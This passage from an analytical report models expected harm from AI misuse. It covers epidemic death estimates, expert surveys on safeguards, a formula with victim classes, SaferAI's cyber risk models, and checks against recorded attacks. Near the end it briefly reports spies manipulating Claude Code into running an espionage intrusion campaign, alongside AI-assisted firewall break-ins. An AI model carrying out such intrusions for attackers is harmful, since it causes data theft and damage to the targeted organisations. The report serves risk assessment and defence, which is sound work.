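Only the last is an estimate of what would happen. The others are cutoffs, and treating a cutoff as an estimate can greatly change the expected deaths. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.5 percent, expected deaths are 1,500 a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people, but 37,500 if each kills 2.5 million.

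Righetti set the model's inputs using historical cases and comparisons with other kinds of event, but the summary table also doesn't list the immunity, vaccines or hospital capacity assumed in the death toll of 2.5 million. The range covers a factor of 100, so it may include both a well-prepared population and a vulnerable one, but readers can't tell which end applies to which population.

The 1918 influenza pandemic is an extreme example. It killed tens of millions of people during a world war, before influenza vaccines, antibiotics or intensive care existed. An analyst who scales that toll up to today's population also assumes the medicine of 1918, which can make the estimate too high. The same method could give too low an estimate for a disease to which people in 1918 had some immunity and people today have none. An analyst who assumes in a worst-case estimate that no treatment works is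 also making an assumption about defenses, as well as about the disease.

Righetti estimates that the AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, and argues that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the 12,000 is an average over many years. Nearly all of those years would have no such epidemic, and an epidemic that did occur would kill far more than 12,000 people. The comparison is useful as a rough guide to importance, but health agencies shouldn't treat 12,000 deaths as the size of an event to plan for.

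Anterola and colleagues were more cautious. They calculated expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks this way, but found the evidence for biology too limited to support a numerical threshold.

### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. These are the experts' median answers:

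| Scenario | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The influenza scenario, with safeguards on AI and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the influenza scenario. The 0.4 percent and 1.5 percent figures are not comparable because they belong to different scenarios, although summaries of the survey put them close together.

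The 0.4 percent also depends on conditions that don't hold today. In the detailed version of the scenario, developers must keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and major economies legally require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. As of December 2026, the US requirement covers only federally funded researchers and is still being phased in. Capable open models are also available, and AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The influenza scenario is hypothetical too, since only about 5 percent of novices with AI finished the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial.

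The condition for 1.5 percent, on the other hand, was already true when the survey came out. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025. Even so, 1.5 percent may not be what experts would estimate for today. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked 77 other forecasters and experts directly about 2028, the median was again 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered again after seeing the trial results. Perhaps people give more weight to a test score when a survey asks them to imagine it than when it has happened, though the participants and the exact definitions also differed.

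The 77 experts disagreed with each other by more than any of these effects. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200. The survey's definition of "human-caused" also included laboratory accidents, so the baseline isn't an estimate of deliberate attacks. The survey is good evidence that experts expect safeguards to matter a lot, but it didn't test whether the safeguards work.

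### How much credit a defense deserves

Critics who think published estimates are too high can point to the many defenses that threat models leave out. An attack has to get past all of them, so even moderately effective defenses could together cut the risk substantially. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found existing studies of the subject "often speculative in nature" and argued that a confident answer requires both a sound threat model and a sound way to test it. A model that leaves out everything after the laboratory work can't meet that standard.

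Others reply that defenses on paper deserve little credit. Chan and colleagues identify a gap for each of the eight kinds of organization they list. The same weakness, such as poor funding, may affect several defenses at once, in which case treating them as independent would overstate their combined strength. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges that the effectiveness of any AI safeguard may vary with the model and how its developer releases it.

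Both sides are right about different defenses. Even an incomplete public health response saves lives, as when a hospital treats only half of its patients well, so a model that omits the response nearly always overestimates deaths. Supplier checks and access controls are different because attackers don't choose suppliers or tools at random and may have other routes. If 80 percent of suppliers screen their orders, screening won't necessarily stop 80 percent of attackers.

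An auditor can deal with this by running the estimate twice, first with only the defenses that are in force and tested, and then with everything that governments and companies have promised. For December 2026, the first version might use these entries:

| Defense or condition | Credit in December 2026 | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Partial, from checks that suppliers already make | Realistic test results, and full effect of the US policy in late 2027 |
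| Managed access | Little for simple tools with published methods, unclear for complex ones | A repeat of ReproBAIT with more tools and without supplied data |
| Law enforcement | A range, with insiders separate from outsiders | Records of plots that police stopped |
| Disease detection | Partial, starting after some spread | Measured detection times in both well-served and poorly served areas |
| Vaccines, drugs and hospital care | Partial, with the delay and supply stated | Exercises that measure how quickly treatment reaches patients |
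| Population health and immunity | A range, not a single historical death toll | Surveys of immunity and access to care |

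## Calculating how much an assumption changes the harm estimate

A register shows which way each assumption probably biases an estimate, but not by how much. To find out, an analyst has to put the assumptions into a formula, change them and see how much the result changes.

### A formula with the victims in it

Expected harm is the average yearly loss that a threat model implies. With victims sorted into classes, it is:

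H = N × Σ (sᵢ × pᵢ × Lᵢ)

- N is the number of attempts in a year.
- i stands for a class of victims, and Σ means adding up the results for all the classes.
- sᵢ is the share of attempts aimed at class i. The shares add up to 1.
- pᵢ is the chance that an attempt on a victim in that class succeeds.
- Lᵢ is the average loss from one success against that class.

A capability test usually gives a value of p for only one kind of target. An analyst who applies that value to everyone assumes that every victim resembles the test target.

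The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI model breaks into a practice network 60 percent of the time. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $100,000, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.60 × $100,000, or $60 million.

Now suppose that only some victims are as weak as the practice network. Others have staff who respond to alerts. A third class is hardened, meaning it has monitoring, prompt updates and tightly restricted administrator accounts.

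| Victim class | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 60% | $50,000 | $9 million |
| Monitored | 50% | 20% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Hardened | 20% | 2% | $1 million | $4 million |
| Total | 100% | | | $23 million |

Multiplying the average chance of success by the average loss overstates the harm here, because the victims with the most to lose are also the hardest to break into. The average chance of success is 28.4 percent and the average loss is $265,000, which would give an estimate of $75 million, more than three times the right answer.

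In the table, attackers still choose victims without regard to their defenses. Criminals can look for easy targets, much as some scammers screen for gullible ones. If 80 percent of attempts go to weak victims, 18 percent to monitored ones and 2 percent to hardened ones, the total rises to $28 million, even though weak victims lose the least per attack.

Finally, AI may make attacks so cheap that criminals attempt five times as many. That brings the total to $140 million.

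The first correction cut the original $60 million estimate by more than half, and the last one raised it to more than twice the original. An auditor who stopped after sorting the victims would have concluded that $60 million was far too high. Showing that a test used unrealistically weak targets therefore does not prove that the harm estimate is too high, because the estimate may also be based on too few attempts.

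### Relative and absolute uplift

The $140 million is the total harm with AI, and some of it would have happened anyway. Suppose that without AI, criminals would make 1,000 attempts with the same preference for weak victims, but only 40, 10 and 1 percent of attempts against the three classes would succeed. The harm would then be $18 million.

Relative uplift is the ratio of the two totals, which is about 7.8. Absolute uplift is the difference, $122 million. A defense can change one without changing the other:

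| | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Ratio | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defense | $18 million | $140 million | 7.8 | $122 million |
| A defense that halves every success rate | $9 million | $70 million | 7.8 | $61 million |
| A defense that halves success only for attackers without AI | $9 million | $140 million | 15.6 | $131 million |

In the second row, the defense prevents $61 million of the added harm, but a study that reported only the ratio would show no benefit. In the third row, AI looks worse by both measures because the harm without AI fell, although the harm with AI did not change.

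A ratio is useful for comparing two AI models on the same task, but you can't convert it into an amount of harm without the baseline, which is a problem for many biology trials. If a model triples a one-in-a-million chance, the chance is only three in a million.

### Required steps and alternative routes

An attack usually consists of several steps, so its chance of success, p, is itself calculated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al., July 2026), which tries to put companies' danger thresholds on a common scale, multiplies the chances of all the steps an attacker has to complete. Five required steps with a 50 percent chance each give an overall chance of about 3 percent (0.5⁵).

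If an attack requires five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the overall chance is about 3 percent. If AI makes one of those steps certain, the overall chance doubles to about 6 percent. But if one of the five had only a 1 percent chance, the attack would succeed only 1 percent of the time even if AI made the other four certain.

Alternative routes work differently, because the attacker needs only one of them. Suppose a criminal has a 30 percent chance of getting into the accounting firm by phishing and a 20 percent chance of getting in through a software flaw. If the criminal can try both and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent. Better phishing defenses could reduce that chance to 20 percent at most, because the software flaw would remain.

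*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds a third case, in which trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose the criminal. The criminal would then pick phishing and have a 30 percent chance of success. An analyst who has measured both routes perfectly could still be far off about the combined chance.

Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of a biological attack have several possible routes. Treating such a stage as a single obstacle understates the attacker's chances.

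### When steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Analysts often have other figures, such as each step's average success rate across all victims. Multiplying those averages can give a very different result because weaknesses tend to occur together. For example, a firm that hasn't updated its file server probably hasn't tested its backups either.

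Another invented case has five required steps. Each step succeeds 80 percent of the time against the careless half of firms and 20 percent of the time against the careful half. The average for every step is 50 percent, so multiplying averages again gives 3 percent. The true figure is about 16 percent, because an attacker will complete all five steps at roughly a third of the careless firms and almost none of the careful ones.

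For alternative routes, multiplying the averages overstates the chance of success rather than understating it. With two routes into these same firms, it gives a 75 percent chance that at least one works, but the true figure is 66 percent. If the first route fails, the firm is probably a careful one, so the second will probably fail too.

Sorting victims into classes removes much of this error because firms in the same class are more alike. This is another reason to include the classes in the formula.

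### SaferAI's nine risk models

The research organization SaferAI made one of the first attempts to fill in such a formula for AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to a state agency that steals weapons designs.

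Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success comes from a series of required steps, which the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. They first estimated every value for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. They linked the values in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using Bayesian networks, to set risk limits.

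To include the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how this value would change if a given task were the hardest one an AI model could solve. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

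This calculation takes a lot of work. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented expert personas.

On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so the increase in total risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times as large as the increase the simulated experts expected.

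The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. This is a concern for anyone who relies on capability tests, which mainly provide evidence about the probabilities.

AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

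*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), SaferAI's earlier pilot study, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data link a benchmark score to what happens in real attacks, so nobody can yet tell which of the nine experts was right.

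### What SaferAI assumed about targets and defenses

The risk models describe victims by size and security maturity. The victim in the small-company scenario has 75 to 250 employees, yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million and mostly basic security. The victim in the matching large-company scenario has up to a few thousand employees, yearly revenue of $250 million to $1 billion and security at least one level higher. These descriptions are far more exact than "reasonably hardened", although the accounting firm, with forty employees, is too small for either category.

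Murray and colleagues decided against modeling one specific network as typical of each class, arguing that a single network can't represent the variety of real ones, that data on specific setups are scarce, and that experts would have had to estimate too many values. This was probably the right choice for a broad estimate, but it means no single number represents how quickly a victim installs updates. An auditor who learns that small firms update faster than expected therefore has to guess which probabilities to change.

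The success rates without AI already reflect existing defenses. The estimates leave out new defenses because the researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The researchers also assumed that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities. Both assumptions raise the estimates. They suggest that a later version could account for safeguards by multiplying the result by the chance of getting past them.

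The estimates are lower than they would be for current AI systems because the risk models represent the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55 percent of Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled Cybench out as an indicator because models were solving about 93 percent of it. For the values tied to Cybench, SaferAI's second set of estimates is now the closer match. It assumes that AI can reliably solve the whole benchmark, and its values are significantly higher.

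### Changing one assumption at a time

A one-at-a-time sensitivity test changes a single assumption to another plausible value and keeps the rest fixed. Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate is well suited to this test because they published all their inputs.

In one estimate, AI would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. The researchers started from about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime costs, divided it among ten kinds of attack, and assumed that AI would add between 2 and 20 percent more attempts of each kind. They set most of the inputs themselves and present the total as an illustration.

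For serious attacks on large companies, the paper uses a success rate of 60 percent because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The paper also calculates the rate step by step, using values from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and gets 8.4 percent. It calls the sevenfold gap an open question. The gap may arise partly because most of the borrowed values match SaferAI's estimates for attackers without AI. That can't explain the whole gap, because elsewhere the paper puts the success rate for these attacks without AI at 50 percent.

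The table shows what this and other changes do to the total. The second and last rows are recalculations from the published inputs.

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Success rate of 8.4% instead of 60% for attacks on large companies | $52 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill and mid-level attacks | $30.7 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year instead of $500 billion | $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion |
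| Existing attackers also reach the success rates assumed for AI-assisted attempts | $164 billion |

The sevenfold disagreement changes the total by less than a quarter. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing, invoice fraud and other common crimes that The Last Ones doesn't test. A model that failed every run of the test would still add $49.9 billion in harm under these assumptions. The capability test therefore has little influence on the total, although it looks like the most solid evidence in the calculation.

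The assumption in the last row has the largest effect. Anterola and colleagues' general formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, but their table counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. If criminals who were already active used the same AI and succeeded as often, their additional successes would add about $96.5 billion.

It also helps to calculate how wrong an input would have to be to change a decision. Anterola and colleagues compare their total with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic under California law. Their central estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the harm from public access to fall below that threshold, so none of the changes in the table would reverse the comparison. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because the law refers to a single incident and their total adds up millions of smaller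 ones.

Access limited to vetted users is a closer call. The paper estimates the added harm at $0.32 billion, or $0.63 billion if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year. That result depends on guesses about how well vetting keeps criminals out, which the paper leaves for auditors to check.

### Changing several assumptions together

One-at-a-time tests can miss the most important effects. In the earlier invented example, take the $28 million estimate, with 1,000 attempts aimed mostly at weak victims, as the starting point:

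| Change | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| None | $28 million |
| Attackers return to the 30-50-20 split | $23 million |
| Success against hardened victims rises from 2% to 50% | $37.6 million |
| Both changes together | $119 million |

Together, the two changes raise harm by $91 million. Tested separately, the first lowers it by $5 million and the second raises it by $9.6 million, so adding the separate results would predict an increase of less than $5 million. The combined effect is larger because harm to hardened victims depends on both how often they are attacked and how often those attacks succeed, and raising either one has little effect while the other is low.

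The two changes would probably also occur together, because criminals have more reason to attack rich, well-defended companies once AI can break into them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in SaferAI's approach in the method paper. A higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but their calculation doesn't connect the two.

A Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to vary all the inputs at once. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the combined uncertainty. SaferAI takes all the values in each draw from the same expert, which keeps that person's optimism or pessimism consistent across the inputs.

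Whether inputs vary together greatly affects the spread of the estimate. Suppose three inputs are multiplied together, and each could be three times too high or too low. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 27. If the errors were independent, they would often partly cancel, and a range with the same confidence level would extend to a factor of about seven (assuming the errors are symmetrical on a multiplicative scale).

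Analysts also want to know how much each input contributes to an increase in harm. The order in which they change the inputs affects the answer. If AI multiplies attempts by five and success by two, harm of $10 million becomes $100 million. The extra attempts account for $40 million of the increase if the analyst changes them first and $80 million if they come last. Murray and colleagues avoid this by using logarithms, so that attempts account for about 70 percent of the increase in either order.

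When they did this for the nine scenarios, no input was the main driver in all of them, and attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any. In the simulated experts' explanations, more attacks raise the risk of arrest and require more equipment. This is a reason to doubt the fivefold rise in the invented example, unless the rise comes from new criminals. The evidence is weak, though, because the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were lower than people's.

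The SaferAI post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that an explicit structure exposes disagreements that can stay hidden when everyone rates a risk "moderate". But a simulation can't reveal an assumption that nobody put into it. If the inputs leave out how defenders respond, the range of estimates will be too narrow no matter how many draws are run.

### Computing budgets push the other way

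Many corrections in an audit lower the estimated chance of success, because test targets tend to be weaker than real ones. Correcting for a limited computing budget raises it. Anterola and colleagues report that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on The Last Ones by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off.

Attackers have the most reason to exceed a test's budget when their victims are valuable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. Spending ten times as much, $1,680, would still be very little for a criminal who hopes to extort money from a company that could lose $1 million.

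The two biases may partly cancel. If the absence of defenders doubled a success rate to a measured 60 percent, the corrected rate would be 30 percent. If a bigger budget then raised that rate by 59 percent, it would be about 48 percent. An auditor who made only the first correction would therefore underestimate the success rate. However, 59 percent is the largest gain reported, at budgets up to 100 million tokens, and gains may not continue indefinitely as budgets grow.

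A score of zero for a class of victims needs particular care because it removes that class from the total. An attack that fails in all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26 percent, even at the tested budget. For the hardened victims in the 30-50-20 example, a 26 percent rate would mean $52 million in losses instead of none.

Anterola and colleagues therefore include the budget in their proposed threshold. A company would have to add safeguards once its model completes The Last Ones often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. Each run would get 100 million tokens, and the number of runs would be fixed in advance. Without a stated budget, a company could stay below the threshold by stopping the test early.

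### Wording the result

A single figure such as "$140 million a year" hides every choice that produced it. A conditional range keeps the important ones attached. For the invented example, it might read:

If criminals make 1,000 to 5,000 attempts a year, aim 80 percent of them at weak victims and succeed against 2 percent of hardened ones, expected losses are $28 million to $140 million. If they aim a fifth of their attempts at hardened victims and succeed against half of those victims, expected losses are $119 million to $595 million. Without AI, expected losses would be about $18 million. These figures assume no new defenses.

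The two ranges are separate because they describe different situations. Merging them into "$28 million to $595 million" would suggest that everything in between is equally plausible, and readers couldn't tell what would move the result from one end to the other. A real estimate should also include the test details from the register and whether the attacker has to get past safeguards.

Neither range is a confidence interval, because nobody has estimated how likely the conditions are. Murray and colleagues aim for stronger statements in their method paper, such as 90 percent confidence that expected damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI model reaches a certain benchmark score. Such statements require a defensible probability range for every input. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which also tries to turn capability tests into risk estimates, warns that all its figures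 are highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. When the evidence is this limited, it is more honest to state the conditions without assigning them probabilities.

The conditions also show what to investigate next. If a regulator's limit were $50 million a year, the first range would cross it at about 1,800 attempts. Counting attempts would then be a better use of money than testing again whether the success rate against weak victims is 60 or 65 percent.

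## Comparing the estimate with recorded attacks

Every condition in a harm estimate is also a prediction about real attacks. If an analyst assumes that criminals aim 80 percent of their attempts at weak victims, most reported break-ins should involve weak victims. The analyst can check this without a new experiment, but incident records have large, systematic gaps.

### Familiar weaknesses

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, reports that AI-assisted attacks in the UK have risen since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers take software built for authorized security testing, in which AI agents run the attack, and connect it to cheap open models or illegally resold access. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that standard security practice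 could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold.

A campaign from early 2026 fits the same pattern. The Hacker News (2026) reports Amazon's finding that a Russian-speaking criminal with little skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries in under six weeks. Amazon did not see the criminal exploit any software flaws. The criminal got in through management ports that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the victims had little in common except the exposed firewalls. The attacker moved on to softer targets after meeting strong defenses.

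These reports support using a weakly defended test network, such as The Last Ones, to represent many real victims, but they provide little evidence about well-defended ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms are weak and 700 are hardened, and attackers break into 30 weak firms and 3 hardened ones. Then 91 percent of the victims are weak. But the attackers' success rate against hardened firms could be 5 percent, if they tried 60, or 100 percent, if they tried only 3. The incident reports would look the same either way, because they don't cover firms that attackers skipped.

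Tests like Zero Energy are therefore still the better evidence about hardened targets. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a week after its report on familiar weaknesses. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency wants organizations to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours.

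### How real victims compare with test targets

Few organizations are close to installing updates within hours. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries over a period ending in late 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the investigations conducted in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

| Fact about victims | Figure | Source |
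|---|---|---|
| Attackers got in through a software flaw | 31% of breaches | Verizon |
| Attackers got in by abusing a login | 13% of breaches | Verizon |
| Flaws on the US government's list of exploited ones that organizations fully fixed | 26%, down from 38% | Verizon |
| Median time to fix one fully | 43 days, up from 32 | Verizon |
| Outside suppliers and partners that fixed all gaps in extra login checks on their cloud accounts | 23% | Verizon |
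| Median time from break-in to detection | 14 days | Kutscher |
| The same for espionage | 122 days | Kutscher |
| Cases in which the victim found the first evidence itself | 52% | Kutscher |

The updates on Zero Energy's machines were at least ten weeks old, longer than the 43-day median. But that median presumably covers only the flaws that organizations fixed. Since three-quarters of the listed flaws were not fully fixed, it is reasonable to assume that many victims run software ten weeks out of date.

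The figure on extra login checks measures how many companies closed gaps in them, not how many use them, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how likely the accounting firm is to require a code.

Starting a test with a foothold can be realistic, because many ransomware attackers start with one too. In 30 percent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often by taking over access from another group. This was the most common way in, and its share had doubled in a year.

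Detection times lend some support to tests without defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, while Mandiant's typical victim took two weeks to notice an intruder. However, a company that removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, so companies in general notice intruders sooner than Mandiant's figure suggests.

The same data weaken the case for relying on the fraud trials, because most of those trials used email. Email phishing accounted for 6 percent of the intrusions in Mandiant's data, and voice phishing for 11 percent. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, the median success rate was 40 percent higher by voice or text message than by email.

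Verizon's ransom figures help estimate the loss per attack. The median payment was $139,875, but 69 percent of ransomware victims didn't pay. Assuming that every victim paid the median would overstate ransom income, and counting only ransoms would leave out the cost of lost work.

### How many flaws attackers use

AI tools find software flaws much faster than attackers exploit them. The security company VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited by the number published in the same period. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this ratio was 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. The number of published flaws rose 45 percent from the previous half-year, while the number newly known to be exploited rose 10 percent, to 495. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found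 with AI.

An estimate that treats every flaw a model finds as a future attack is therefore far too high. But if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws still rises. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws by November 13 and that the share was still about 1.4 percent. If that share applies to all of them, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws, more than 900 of them since the end of June.

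The share also doesn't measure the number of victims. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one computer or 100,000, and the FortiGate campaign doesn't count at all because the attackers didn't use a flaw.

Sources disagree about how quickly exploitation starts. VulnCheck's median is 80 days after publication. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on data from Rapid7, another security company. A firm that fixes flaws in 43 days would be ahead of most attacks by VulnCheck's figure but usually too late by Rapid7's. The companies may be counting different flaws, and VulnCheck notes that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication. An auditor should calculate the estimate with each figure and see whether the result changes.

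### An espionage campaign against about 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known AI-run attack. In mid-September 2025, spies manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into carrying out much of the campaign itself. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the spies tried to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that "a subset" of the intrusions succeeded.

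This case is unusually useful because it includes the number of targets as well as the successes. It shows that AI-run attacks weren't confined to small, neglected networks even in 2025. But the success rate is unknown because the successes are described only as "a subset" of the targets. Three successes out of 30 would be 10 percent, and ten would be 33 percent. Even a known count of three would be compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 27 percent.

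Anthropic banned the accounts, so the attackers may have had less time than they wanted. If so, the recorded success rate would underestimate how often an attacker using an unmonitored model would succeed. Large organizations can also have neglected servers, so an auditor who doesn't know how each target was set up can't assume that the successful attacks were against hardened networks.

### Possible attacks and profitable ones

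Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although nearly all of them have bad security habits. They answered that an attacker who targets people in bulk has to make money on average, and an attack can work well on some people and still lose money overall. If an attacker needed only one weak point, as is usually assumed, almost everyone would be a victim.

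Their example is a person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Someone who knows the name can open the account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts are worth. In general, a mass attack pays only if

p × G > c

where p is the chance of success per person, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost per person attacked. Suppose one person in 500 has such a password and each account yields $400. The average gain is 80 cents per person. If it takes $5 of work to learn a dog's name, the attacker loses $4.20 per person, and nobody bothers.

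The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that c stays high, because AI can lower c. If a model reads social media for 10 cents per person, the loss becomes a profit of 70 cents. An attack that nobody had used becomes worth trying on everyone, even though the victims haven't changed. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly warns that attackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organizations used to tolerate. The FortiGate campaign is a real example, since AI made it cheap to do the tedious work of checking thousands of firewalls for weak passwords.

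But not all cheaper attacks become profitable. Only one thief can empty an account, so if ten thieves work through the same list, each averages 8 cents per person on it and loses money if each attempt costs 10 cents. AI may also do little to cut the cost of moving stolen money. A bank that sees many such thefts can also require a login code, which lowers p for everyone.

The reasoning still holds, but past attack rates are no longer a safe guide to how many attacks are profitable. VulnCheck's first-half figures fit the original conclusion, since possible attacks grew faster than actual ones. The rise reported by the NCSC came later and suggests that the boundary between profitable and unprofitable attacks is moving. An analyst should estimate c for each kind of attack and check whether AI pushes it below p × G, instead of assuming either that old attack rates will continue or that every possible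 attack will happen.

The argument doesn't apply to attackers who aren't after money. The spies in the case Anthropic reported chose a few dozen targets, and stealing one set of secrets could justify the whole operation.

### What incident records miss

Some intrusions leave no trace that anyone can find later. Kutscher describes spies who stayed in networks for almost 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. By the time the victim notices the intrusion, it can no longer tell how the attackers got in.

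AI use is even harder to see. The NCSC finds that the new attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, but defenders are also most likely to notice noisy attacks. A quiet attacker who used AI could go unrecorded or be recorded as an ordinary criminal.

Official lists have large gaps too. VulnCheck runs decoy systems to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against these decoys, and only 12 of those were on the US government's list. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days on VulnCheck decoys running a medical-records program. The attacks involved eight flaws, none of them on the list. Attacks on decoys show that attackers are trying to exploit these flaws, but not that any clinic lost data.

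Victims often say little or nothing about attacks, and Verizon blames a "culture of secrecy" for the missing details in many of its cases. If underreporting only lowers the total, it biases an estimate in a known direction. Underreporting is a worse problem when some kinds of victims report more than others, because the data then misrepresent who the victims are.

Most of the reports also come from companies with something to sell. VulnCheck published many of the medical-records flaws itself and sells information about attacks on them. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) stresses slow patching, and Tenable sells products that help companies find what to patch. Anthropic's report showed that its model was dangerous when misused, but also that the company could catch the attackers. These commercial interests don't make the figures false. Garrity, for instance, concludes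 that AI flaw-finding has been overhyped, which is not an obvious way to attract customers. An auditor should check how a company counted and whether anyone without the same interest found something similar.

Reports of one attack that all rely on the same investigation are one source for an audit, though they can look like independent confirmation. For example, OECD's *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary of a news article, and the news stories about the attack rely on Amazon's investigation.

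Finally, the statistics lag behind the models. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw research, so AI probably isn't the main reason software flaws became the most common way in. Mandiant likewise doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Attackers also need time to acquire new capabilities. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, the gap AISI measured, they will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. No attacks like the one on Zero Energy have been recorded as of December 2026, which we would expect even if such attacks are coming.

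### Past biological attacks and exercises

No publicly known biological attack has depended on AI, so auditors have no case like the FortiGate campaign to compare with a biological threat model. They can still check parts of the model against three older cases.

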